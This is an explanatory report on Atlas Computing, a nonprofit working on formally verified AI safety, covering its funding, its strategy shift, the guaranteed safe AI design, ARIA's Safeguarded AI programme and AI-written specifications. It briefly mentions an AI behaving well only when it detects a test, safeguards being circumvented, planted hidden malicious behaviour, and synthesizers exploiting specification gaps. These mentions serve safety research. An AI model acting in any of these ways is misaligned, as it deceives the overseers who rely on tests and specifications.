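# Atlas Computing and the push for provably safe, formally verified AI

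## What Atlas Computing is, who funds it and how its strategy changed

Atlas Computing is a small American nonprofit that works on AI safety. It formed in October 2023 under Evan Miyazono, a physicist by training, who has led it since. For most of its first two years, it focused on the idea that people should write rules for an AI system's output in a mathematical language, and that the system should have to prove its output obeys them. "Humanity needs tools to set rules that AI must prove it's obeying," the group wrote in an early directory entry, PL Network's *Atlas Computing Initiative*. In August 2025 Atlas changed its strategy. It now looks for neglected risks of any kind from powerful AI and tries to recruit people to address them.

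The original idea uses a few terms from computer science. A formal specification states in a mathematical language what a system must and must not do. A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that a program meets the specification for every input the specification covers, and producing one is called formal verification. A proof checker, such as the core of Lean or Rocq, is a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. For a program that sorts lists, the specification would require the output to be in order and to contain exactly the items of the input. A proof would show that the program does this for every list, while testing can check only some of them.

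Proof checkers are attractive for AI safety because they work the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. The user has to trust the checker and the specification, but does not have to trust or understand the model. The specification is the weaker of the two. For example, if the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Checking that a specification matches what people intended is called specification validation, and it is separate from checking code. It became the subject of Atlas's main software project, the Specification IDE.

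### Founding and first plans

Miyazono earned a doctorate in applied physics at Caltech and then led research at Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin cryptocurrency. He started a research grant programme there and directed several special projects, according to *Evan Miyazono*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences. One of these projects was the proposal for an "Open Agency Architecture", an AI safety design by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. Dalrymple took the design to ARIA, a British government research agency, as the Safeguarded AI programme. Atlas set out to build tools around it, without ARIA money.

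Daniel Windham joined Miyazono as software lead and later became chief technology officer. He had co-led software development for STITCHES, a set of tools from the US military research agency DARPA for making separate systems work together, and had worked on programming environments at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Windham*. Windham and Miyazono were the only staff and had no office when Miyazono published *Announcing Atlas Computing* on 12 April 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

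In the scheme that Atlas Computing set out there, a user, who might be a person or an institution, writes a specification that lists at least the baseline safety requirements, and examines it with tools that involve no machine learning. A separate system then generates candidate solutions, each with evidence that it satisfies the specification, and software reviews the evidence automatically. Answers from general-purpose models of the time had to be reviewed by hand, if they were reviewed at all.

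Atlas offered this as an addition to other safety methods. It compared the plan with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model on written principles, which are so nuanced that only a language model can interpret and enforce them at scale. Atlas wanted to take the part that is objective enough to check mechanically and enforce it without a learned judge. It also argued that even partial progress would produce tools that help people review the output of AI systems. That argument is likely to hold. The case for mechanical enforcement depends on how much of what people mean by "safe" they can state in a formal language, which nobody knew in 2024.

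Atlas chose two projects with this doubt in mind. The first was to use AI to reduce the work that formal methods require, with tools that would extract specifications from old code or plain English, then write both the program and the proof. The second was a competition to predict the toxicity of chemicals, modeled on CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein structures. A specification language is easier to create for software than for toxicity, because a program is already a formal object. For toxicity, which depends on how bodies respond to a chemical, Atlas hoped that a list of measurable biological effects could serve as an objective language.

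The toxicity project made no visible progress. Miyazono had made it a low priority by February 2024, although he aimed to find money and a leader for it that year, according to *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2024), the letter he sends to supporters every few months. None of his letters from 2025 or early 2026 mentions it. Atlas therefore never carried out its planned practical test of its argument that specifications can extend beyond software.

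The other project moved faster. In the July 2024 *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono announced a report, written with Shaowei Lin of the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, on AI tools that would make formal methods specialists far more productive. Atlas then contracted with Topos so that Lin and Windham could spend the rest of the year building prototypes based on the report. Atlas is also listed among the grant sources on Topos Institute's *Supporters* page. That summer, Atlas also hired Mishaal Lahkani for operations and Bogdan Stanciu as product lead.

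Atlas chose to be a nonprofit because it thought that if this design turned out to be the best answer to AI risk, the intellectual property and support should be open to anyone who follows good safety practice. A nonprofit could still help start companies, but it would have to support any willing partner. The announcement does not extend that commitment to the companies that come out of Atlas, which mattered somewhat more once people and projects began to leave.

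### Who pays for it

Metagov, Atlas's fiscal host (an organisation that holds funds on behalf of a project), handles much of Atlas's money through a public account on Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* page. By spring 2026 the account had received $2,070,077 and paid out $1,902,970. The table lists the larger receipts alongside grants that funders have announced or recommended but that do not appear on that page under the funder's name.

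| Source of funds | Amount | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund at Silicon Valley Bank | $805,000 | from April 2024 | Received |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $360,000 | from March 2025 | Received |
| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 | from February 2025 | Received |
| Protocol Labs | $250,000 | from May 2024 | Received |
| Vanguard Charitable | $170,000 | from July 2024 | Received |
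| Amazon | $75,000 | from February 2026 | Received |
| Good Forever Foundation | $40,000 | from March 2025 | Received |
| Banyan Collective | $16,000 | from April 2024 | Received |
| Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | no date given | Announced |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,049,000 | 2026 round | Recommended |
| Dustin Moskovitz, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $727,000 | 2026 round | Recommended |

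At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), independent assessors recommend grants, and donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, fund them. In February 2024 Miyazono reported $800,000 "in-flight" from SFF in speculation grants, which are advances on a grant round. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), an organisation can receive more in advances than the assessors later recommend for it. The announcement does not list Atlas among its recommendations, so the $800,000 is weak evidence of what the assessors thought of Atlas.

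The money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) probably reached Atlas as the $805,000 from Silicon Valley Bank. The size and timing fit, and SFF sometimes pays through outside donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor directs gifts to charity. This is an inference, because the donors behind such accounts aren't disclosed. The $360,000 from Silicon Valley Community Foundation may also have come from SFF, which has an account there, but so do many other donors. About 65% of the money in the public account of Atlas's funding came through such intermediaries.

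In April 2024, Atlas announced that it had raised nearly $1 million, mainly from SFF and Protocol Labs. Most of that had probably been pledged but not yet received. The first receipts in the public account date from that month, and Protocol Labs' money began to arrive in May. Both funders did pay for the report with Topos, as Miyazono acknowledged in July.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in AI safety, recommended a $100,000 grant for Atlas to explore topics in technical AI safety and write concrete proposals for possible later funding. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, leaves the award date blank on its grant page, *Atlas Computing*. The grant came from the budget for building up the field and paid for planning, so it should not count as a judgment on any tool.

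Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funded an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating formal specifications of computer code. Its award pages don't give the amount, so the $300,000 in the public account may be all or only part of the award.

Smaller sums came from individuals and from Earendil, a company that grew out of Atlas. The ACX Grants programme also gave $40,000 to a workshop that Miyazono co-organised, but that money was for regranting, so it is not part of Atlas's budget.

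### Handing work on

Atlas said in its first announcement that successful projects would become independent start-ups or focused research organizations (FROs). An FRO is a time-limited nonprofit team that delivers one technical project too large for a university group and unsuited to a start-up. The first project to leave Atlas had little to do with proofs.

In the summer of 2024 Atlas took on Mehmet Sencan for three months to prototype "hardware-enabled governors", devices that would enforce rules on how people use AI chips. Miyazono compared this to nuclear inspection, saying that no agency can post an inspector beside every atom of uranium but that something similar might work for processors. By March 2025, according to *Atlas Computing updates*, he was moving this work into a separate company, Earendil, LLC, where he would be senior adviser. Earendil's main job was to write technical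 designs and manufacturing recipes for the layers that protect a chip against tampering.

Funding prompted the split. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had run a special round for such devices, and it lists two recommendations for Earendil in that round, one for security layers and one for standards. They total $1,342,000 from Tallinn and the investor Blake Borgeson, well above the $800,000 in advances that Atlas itself had reported a year earlier. Earendil was Atlas's clearest early success in starting organisations, and it came from a side project that one contractor began on a three-month engagement.

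Jason Gross's case is harder to judge. Atlas hired Gross, a specialist in formal verification, for the ten months of its grant to build specification tools, and Miyazono reported the hiring in the same March letter. The letter was a late first-quarter update, so Gross had probably started some weeks earlier. Less than four weeks after the letter, in the April 2025 *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono wrote that Atlas had "spun out Jason Gross early" to pursue "moonshot autoformalization projects", which use AI to translate ordinary language into a formal one. Gross went on to co-found Theorem, a start-up that works on software verification. Atlas can fairly say that it gave him a place to start, but it lost him well before the grant ran out, and the credit for Theorem's work since then belongs to Theorem.

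To fill the gap, Atlas brought in Alexandre Rademaker part-time, and Lin, who had left Topos, returned briefly, also part-time. Both worked on the Specification IDE. The Beneficial AI Foundation also joined the project as a partner. Atlas would supply and validate the specifications, and the foundation would prove that code met them.

In August 2025 Miyazono partly moved to Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up FROs, as a research fellow. Atlas Computing told its supporters that his efforts on formal verification and hardware governance would continue, but that many of them would now be done under Convergent's name because both made more sense at the scale of an FRO. He conceded that these efforts had been much of his work at Atlas. A verification project he has worked on since then is therefore not necessarily an Atlas project.

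### Conferences and workshops

From the start, Atlas put a good part of its effort into bringing people together. Miyazono's goals for 2024 included a 200-person conference on AI designs with provable safety properties. He had found people at DARPA, the National Security Agency, Amazon Web Services and elsewhere who favoured using AI to spread formal verification. Most of them saw the main obstacle as a shortage of trained people, which a conference could help reduce.

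The events that followed were smaller and later. In December 2024, Atlas helped run a small workshop in Berkeley on producing proofs with AI. The Guaranteed Safe AI Summit came next, and was apparently the meeting Atlas had scheduled for 7–9 March 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area. It drew about 40 people from research, industry and philanthropy who were interested in AI designs with measurable safety guarantees. Miyazono claimed "a few small wins" from it and hoped for one large collaboration.

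Atlas had also planned a workshop on AI and formalization in Ottawa for May 2025, alongside a software engineering conference, but postponed it in favour of a bigger event. This became FMxAI 2025, a meeting of specialists in formal methods and machine learning, which Atlas had scheduled for early October in the Bay Area. In the November 2025 *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono reported that 70% of the attendees who answered a survey would come again and highly recommend the event to colleagues. He did not say how many people had attended or answered, so the figure shows little beyond goodwill. The Open Collective account includes a project for reimbursements for a second FMxAI event, in June 2026.

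### The change of August 2025

In the August letter that announced Miyazono's fellowship, Atlas also described what it called a new take on its strategy. It would make it easy for specialists to work on "the most important, neglected problems related to powerful AI". Atlas would keep a list of these problems, with possible solutions and the skills each would need, then help a small group with those skills get started. The solution might be a company, a nonprofit, a think tank, a project inside an AI lab or a change in policy, and it no longer had to involve formal specifications.

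Part of the reason was that the two largest efforts had grown too big for a group of Atlas's size and were better suited to Convergent Research. In April, Miyazono had already sensed that funders wanted large coordinated programmes in hardware governance and AI-assisted verification, and had begun writing proposals that Atlas or other experts could carry out. With the verification work moving elsewhere, Atlas needed something else to do. Tzu Kit Chan, who had joined as chief of staff, helped work out where Atlas had an advantage and shape the new plan.

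Miyazono gave the other reason six months later, in the February 2026 *Atlas Computing updates*. He wrote that many grantmakers complain that too few organisations have the knowledge, contacts and approach to solve the most important problems. Grantmakers usually respond by waiting for a founder with an idea and then funding the founder. Atlas proposed to start from the problem, design the solution most likely to work, and only then recruit people to carry it out. The Earendil episode lends this some support, since funders backed a team that had formed around a specific problem. Gross's departure is weaker evidence, because he left to follow his own ideas.

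Atlas passed the verification agenda to other organisations and kept its work of spotting gaps and finding people. Neither explanation for this change involves a finding that proofs could not make AI safe, so treating the change as evidence against formal verification could be misleading, as could citing Atlas after August 2025 as an organisation devoted to it.

Atlas's broader focus was immediately visible in its work. On 11 August 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a proposal by Miyazono, listed on its *Evan Miyazono* page, for the US Defense Department to lead exercises in which one team plants hidden malicious behaviour in AI models and another tries to find it. By February 2026 Atlas had a list of challenges ranging from the theft of model weights to biosecurity, and a separate list of about 20 in cybersecurity. Miyazono described the goal as an "AI Resilient"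 future.

Some verification work stayed at Atlas. Rademaker remained there as a formal methods researcher while serving as technical lead of CSLib, a project to express the concepts of an undergraduate computer science degree in Lean. He also launched an effort to formalize a library that Amazon Web Services uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Amazon's $75,000 began to arrive the same month Miyazono reported this, though its purpose is not given in the public account.

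Staffing the new strategy took longer than planned. In November 2025 Miyazono hoped to have a small group of "field strategists" start in December or January. In February 2026 he was still recruiting and raising money, and had moved the start to later in the quarter. Windham last appears in the March 2025 letter, and no later letter mentions his leaving. In spring 2026 Open Collective listed two team members, Chan and Rademaker.

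The account held $167,107 at that point, less than five months of the annual budget that Open Collective estimated for it. Atlas may well have had money elsewhere, since it obtained its own charitable status from the US tax authority in 2025 and no longer needed Metagov to receive donations. The SFF's 2026 recommendation of $2,776,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz is among the larger awards in a round worth $63.64 million. If the donors pay it in full, it will exceed everything that had passed through the public account since 2024. The receiving charity is Convergent Research and the stated purpose is general support, so the money is not reserved for formal verification.

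## The guaranteed safe AI design and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Atlas took its safety design from guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals in which an AI system may act only after software has checked evidence that the action is safe enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field.

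"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that testing is not enough to establish safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A test can find a failure, but it cannot show that no others remain, and a capable system might behave well only when it detects a test. For systems that could do serious damage, the paper calls for developers to give an upper limit on the probability of harm, with an argument that outsiders can check.

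### Where the design came from

Several people had reached similar ideas separately. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argued against giving important tasks to a single opaque agent. He preferred that people guide the work and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, turned this into a more specific plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022). The plan separates three jobs: modelling the world and finding out what people want, using that model to plan, and acting in real time.

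The plan depended on several hypotheses. One was that AI could help build a model of the world accurate enough to be useful but still understandable to people. Another was that people could list features of the future whose absence would make a catastrophe unlikely. Dalrymple expected that if a hypothesis was wrong, someone would notice before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a disaster. That seems optimistic for the world model, since an error in it may show up only after deployment.

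*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) approaches the subject from computer security. It proposes that powerful hardware refuse to run any program without a proof that it follows set rules, extending a 1990s technique called proof-carrying code. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem. People would keep control of the specification. The paper calls this the only path to controllable AI. The 2024 paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, is more modest and treats guaranteed safe AI as part of a portfolio that also includes testing.

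### How the parts work together

Suppose a water company uses the 2024 design to build an AI system that runs the pumps at a reservoir.

1. **People write a safety specification.** Here it might require the water to stay below the top of the dam for the next 24 hours.
2. **A world model predicts what a proposed action would do.** It describes how the pumps, rain and rivers change the water level. Where nobody can give reliable odds, for example on what the operator of a dam upstream will do, the model can list the possibilities without assigning them probabilities.
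3. **The AI proposes a pumping schedule with evidence that it meets the specification.** The design makes no demands on how the AI works or how its developer trained it.
4. **A verifier checks the evidence against the specification and the world model.** In the strongest version it is a proof checker, which may need only a few hundred lines of code written by people. If the check fails, the schedule never reaches the pumps.

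Dalrymple and his co-authors also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If the water rises faster than the model allows, a simpler backup controller should take over, because switching the pumps off might be dangerous too.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales are separate, so a Level 4 world model does not correspond to a Level 4 verifier.

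| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
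| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised cases |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for bad inputs |
| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
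| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Level 6 combined with guided search |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7 with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read |

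Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. For formal proofs, the authors consider Level 9 enough, because people can trust a simple checker without reading the proof. Constitutional AI, which Atlas compared with its own plan, would have a Level 2 specification.

High levels are realistic in some settings. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but a system that deals with the public or the economy would probably need a model that AI has learned or written. One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it.

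### What the guarantee is worth

In its simplest form, the guarantee is an inequality:

P(π violates φ, according to m) ≤ ε

Here π is the policy the AI uses to choose its actions, φ is the safety specification, m is the world model and ε is the risk that society will accept. If the world model contains several possible versions of the world, the inequality must hold in all of them.

The phrase "according to m" matters a great deal. Suppose the verifier proves that ε is 0.0001 for the reservoir, but engineers see a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The proof offers no protection in that case, so the bound has to assume the worst:

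0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.050095

The overall bound is about 0.05, which is about 500 times weaker than the one the verifier proved. Even a proof with ε at zero would leave it at 0.05. The true risk could be much lower, because a flawed model does not make a flood certain, but the proof cannot show that it is. The 5% is also a human judgment that no proof checker can confirm.

Small errors in the model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model with at most a small probability δ of being wrong at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps should then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. They suggest certifying a system for a limited period and switching it to a safe mode if it fails recertification.

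### Can anyone model people and biology?

Most of the criticism concerns the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail. Their proof did not cover the physical landing, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

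Biology looks even harder to model. Dickson described a 2022 simulation of a very simple cell, with two billion atoms, that covered only 20 minutes of the cell's life. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person could mean simulating trillions of more complex cells for years. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would solve the modelling problem in time.

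The 2024 paper anticipates part of this. Its authors reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, with a correspondingly weaker guarantee. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least written down where a regulator can challenge them. Their boldest reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This shows at most that an accurate model could exist, and it might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read.

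"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. It proposes listing the things people might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This is sound in principle, but a long enough list could make the system useless. For example, a household robot that must be safe whatever a person does near it might never be allowed to move.

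Omohundro answered Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. They also don't have to simulate everything, because a physicist can prove limits on the motion of a weight on a spring without calculating its path. His main example was bridges, which engineers build with great confidence from design rules, equations and tables of material properties. A proof checker could confirm that an AI's bridge design follows those rules.

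The bridge example suits established engineering, but it also shows how much engineers have to learn first. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before engineers understood the theory better. Nobody has comparable design rules for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

The two sides sometimes argued about different claims. A reader of Dickson's post on the Alignment Forum objected that the 2024 paper does not call for simulating whole bodies, and quoted its proposal for DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, because a machine can check an order against a list of forbidden sequences. But Dickson's criticism fully applies to the "bioengineering agent" the paper also describes, which would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful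 uses stays below a bound.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library and gave feedback on the 2024 paper, made a related complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said a world model moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also objected that neural networks are far too large to verify. That objection matters less for the guaranteed safe AI design, since a verifier can check a proposed action without analysing the network that produced it.

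### Can anyone define harm?

Even a perfect world model would need a specification, and "do not harm anyone" is hard to express mathematically. The 2024 paper proposes a causal definition of harm. Under this definition, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and another action would have led to a better one.

For example, an AI might recommend a drug that leaves a patient's health at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, when another drug would have brought it to 0.8. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.7 but not if it is 0.3, even though the patient missed the same improvement in both cases. The definition is precise, but the result depends on a default and a health scale that someone has to choose. The paper describes the definition as only a starting point and says that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

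An easier substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well at first but can become unreliable once a powerful system starts optimising for it. Neural networks could recognise harm that people cannot define, as in a Level 4 specification, but the guarantee would then depend partly on a learned model, which Atlas had wanted to avoid.

Dalrymple's answer, in discussing the Open Agency Architecture, was to formalize a cautious property that rules out some of the worst outcomes and secures a basic minimum of good ones, rather than everything people value. He compared this to the way laws draw clear lines around certain acts. The 2024 paper adds that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can require a car not to hit pedestrians even though they can't formally define what it means to recognise one correctly in every image.

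This works best when the harm is close to the system. One commenter on Dickson's post noted that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that the same program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet would require describing everything the program might damage.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that specifying correct behaviour faces limits in theory as well as in practice. One result is that even simplified forms of an AI checking its own meaning are NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general solution is known. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because chip designers routinely use software that solves NP-complete problems, and the cases they meet are often much easier than the worst ones.

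Some sceptics of formal verification came to like the approach. Quinn Dougherty, a specialist in proof assistants, had spent years telling people that formal verification was not the answer to AI safety. In the July 2024 issue of the newsletter *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dougherty explained that the earlier hope had been to write "alignment" into a specification and prove the whole system correct. The newer proposals treated safety as a matter of degree and used several imperfect layers to make up for each other's weaknesses. Dougherty also admitted to a bias, having built a career on proof assistants.

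### What Atlas took on

None of the paper's authors worked at Atlas, and the acknowledgements do not mention it. The paper's connection to Atlas was through Protocol Labs, where Miyazono and Dalrymple had worked together. Miyazono clarified in April 2024 that Dalrymple was not an Atlas employee. Atlas also appears to have received no ARIA money, since ARIA is not among the named sources of the larger payments into its public account up to spring 2026.

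ARIA was to study the basic questions, using physical systems such as Britain's electricity grid, while Atlas was to build usable tools and find users for them without waiting for ARIA's results. Atlas reasoned that government departments would adopt the programme's results more readily if they were already using such tools when it ended. Dougherty thought the position papers badly needed a roadmap with staffing estimates, and credited Atlas with writing one.

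Atlas's public claims sometimes went further than the research. In its PL Network entry, Atlas promised that the Open Agency Architecture would let people show that "any system built has safety properties". The 2024 paper contains no such promise and describes world models and specifications as unsolved problems.

The planned toxicity contest was Atlas's attempt to work on those problems outside software. Its specification language would be a list of measurable biological effects, which people could use to require a drug-designing AI to show that a molecule stayed within set limits. Toxicity was a difficult choice. Dalrymple and his co-authors use it as an example of a question that even a perfect theory of physics could not settle, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to measure.

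Atlas never ran the contest, but other researchers organised their own, the Tox24 challenge. It asked entrants to predict from a chemical's structure how strongly it binds to transthyretin, a protein in the blood. Binding strength is one laboratory measurement and falls far short of a general specification of "not toxic". *Which modern AI methods provide accurate predictions of toxicological endpoints?* (2025) analyses the challenge.

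Even progress on such predictions is difficult to measure. Neural networks beat older methods in the Tox21 challenge of 2015, but later benchmarks altered the dataset, so results from different studies are no longer comparable. According to *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025), it is unclear how much the field has improved since. A well-run contest would therefore have been useful, but it would have tested the world model more than the specification, since entrants can correctly predict every effect on a list even if the list omits an important one.

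### How ARIA changed course

ARIA budgeted £59 million for the programme, according to an early version of its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan had three parts: a platform for writing world models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI that could use the platform, and applications in industry. ARIA ultimately hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify an AI's output before letting it through.

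By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the skills he had planned to fund would probably arrive soon anyway. When he told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams applying, ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't just stop.

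A revised thesis followed in May 2026 under a new programme director, Nora Ammann, who had co-written the 2024 paper. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools for modelling and verification. One reason she gave, which Dalrymple had not mentioned in the interview, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

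This is a considerable retreat from the original aim, although ARIA described its vision as unchanged. A gatekeeper protects the public only if the developers of dangerous systems use one, while a verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, protects whoever installs it, even if no AI company cooperates. The firewall also needs a much smaller world model, one that describes software, hardware and what an attacker can do. The change moves ARIA away from problems that critics considered hopeless and towards those where formal verification has already worked.

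It also brought ARIA closer to Atlas, which had focused mainly on software from the start. ARIA's revised programme includes tools to help people write and examine specifications, which resemble the work Atlas took on in 2024.

Ammann's thesis leaves several of the critics' points open. Ammann suggests that for models of epidemics, the climate or the economy, verification may have to check whether a model is consistent, because nobody can prove it correct. The thesis also lists as unsolved Dickson's question of how a buyer can know that a proof describes the system in front of them. Ammann acknowledges that AI's usefulness for verification still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and in May 2026 it still had money to allocate for applications.

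## Writing formal specifications with AI and checking what they say

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. A specification that requires only ascending order would accept a program that turns [3, 1, 2] into an empty list. The user could add that the output must have the same set of elements as the input. That rules out the empty list but still lets the program turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2], since a set ignores repeats. To capture what the user wanted, the specification must also require each element to appear as many times in the output as in the input.

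A proof that a program meets either of the weaker specifications would be valid but useless to someone who wants a sorted list. An AI that writes better proofs would not help, because the specification doesn't match the user's intent.

Specifications usually have two parts, and either can be wrong. A precondition describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition describes the correct outputs for each of them. If the postcondition is too weak, a verifier can approve a bad program, and if it is too strict, correct programs fail verification. If the precondition excludes every possible input, any program satisfies the specification because there are no cases to check.

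### The toolchain Atlas proposed

Atlas and Shaowei Lin wrote the 2024 report *A Toolchain for AI-Assisted Code Specification, Synthesis and Verification*. In *Safety by Shared Synthesis*, a talk on the report, Lin (2024) argued that formal verification had been too expensive for all but the simplest or most critical parts of infrastructure, and that AI could make it widespread within years. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* cites an estimate that verified code in one project cost about twice as much as comparable unverified code, and lists four kinds of tool that could reduce the cost.

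| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification generator | A description in plain language | A formal specification | It leaves out a requirement or invents one |
| Specification reviewer | One or more specifications | Explanations, comparisons and unusual cases | It misses the case that would reveal a fault |
| Program synthesizer | A formal specification | A program | It exploits a gap in the specification, or finds no program |
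| Prover | A program and its specification | A proof or other evidence | It finds no proof, even though the program is correct |

The proof checker rejects a program that violates its specification, but it can't detect a bad specification, so most of the risk lies in generating and reviewing the specification.

In an earlier talk, *AI-assisted coding* (2024), Lin preferred "correct-by-construction" synthesis to the way language models normally write code, one token after another. This method builds the program from the specification in steps that each preserve correctness. It could make proofs much easier to obtain, but any error in the specification would carry over into the program.

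Lin's term "shared synthesis" means building the specification, the program and the proof collaboratively. The three tend to develop together, since a failed proof is often the first sign of a faulty specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of 12,504 tasks for AI systems that write verified programs, keeps some incomplete and inconsistent specifications because repairing them is part of the job.

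Atlas also expected savings after a program was finished. If a library the program relied on changed, a developer could generate a new version of the program from the old specification. That would be safe only if the specification covered everything users depended on, because any behaviour it left out could change without warning.

### The Specification IDE

In 2025, Atlas used its Schmidt Sciences grant to begin prototyping the Specification IDE, which combines a generator and a reviewer. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is an application for writing and testing code. Schmidt Sciences expected the tool to help test the accuracy of AI systems that write code.

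That March, Miyazono wrote that the prototypes would turn plain-language descriptions of cryptography into formal specifications. Cryptography was a sensible place to start because standards bodies publish detailed descriptions of each algorithm, most operations have exactly one correct result, and a small mistake can ruin the security of the whole system. Writing the specifications is therefore closer to translating than to deciding what people want. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar but independent project. Its team wrote Lean specifications for two published standards, the SHA-3 hash function and ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers.

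Atlas hoped to try the same framework on other kinds of policy. In April Miyazono mentioned "a little preliminary interest" in formalizing non-software rules for AI systems. That would matter more for AI safety than cryptography does, but it is much harder because most such rules aren't based on a detailed standard.

Atlas planned to write the specifications and leave the proofs to the Beneficial AI Foundation. This separation helps because someone who has to produce a proof is tempted to choose a specification that is easy to prove. But the foundation's proofs could not reveal a requirement that Atlas had forgotten, so Atlas had to validate its specifications carefully.

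By mid-April 2025 Atlas had shared part of its grant proposal and a four-slide explanation, started writing monthly progress reports for Schmidt Sciences, and promised demonstrations on its blog and GitHub page. Miyazono's letters from that spring describe prototypes but give no measure of how often the generated specifications were right. The best evidence on whether such a tool can work comes from other groups.

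### How well AI writes specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, stated in ordinary English, an agent had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The Beneficial AI Foundation and Convergent Research, where Miyazono is a fellow, both funded the work.

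Grading was the difficult part because Verus specifications are logical statements, which a computer cannot normally run. The team extended Verus to turn them into ordinary Rust code that checks whether a given case satisfies the specification. It then tested each specification on an average of about 230 cases, covering valid and invalid inputs and correct and incorrect outputs. Many came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. A specification passed only if it gave the right result for every case.

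| Model | Accepted every valid case | Also rejected every invalid case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
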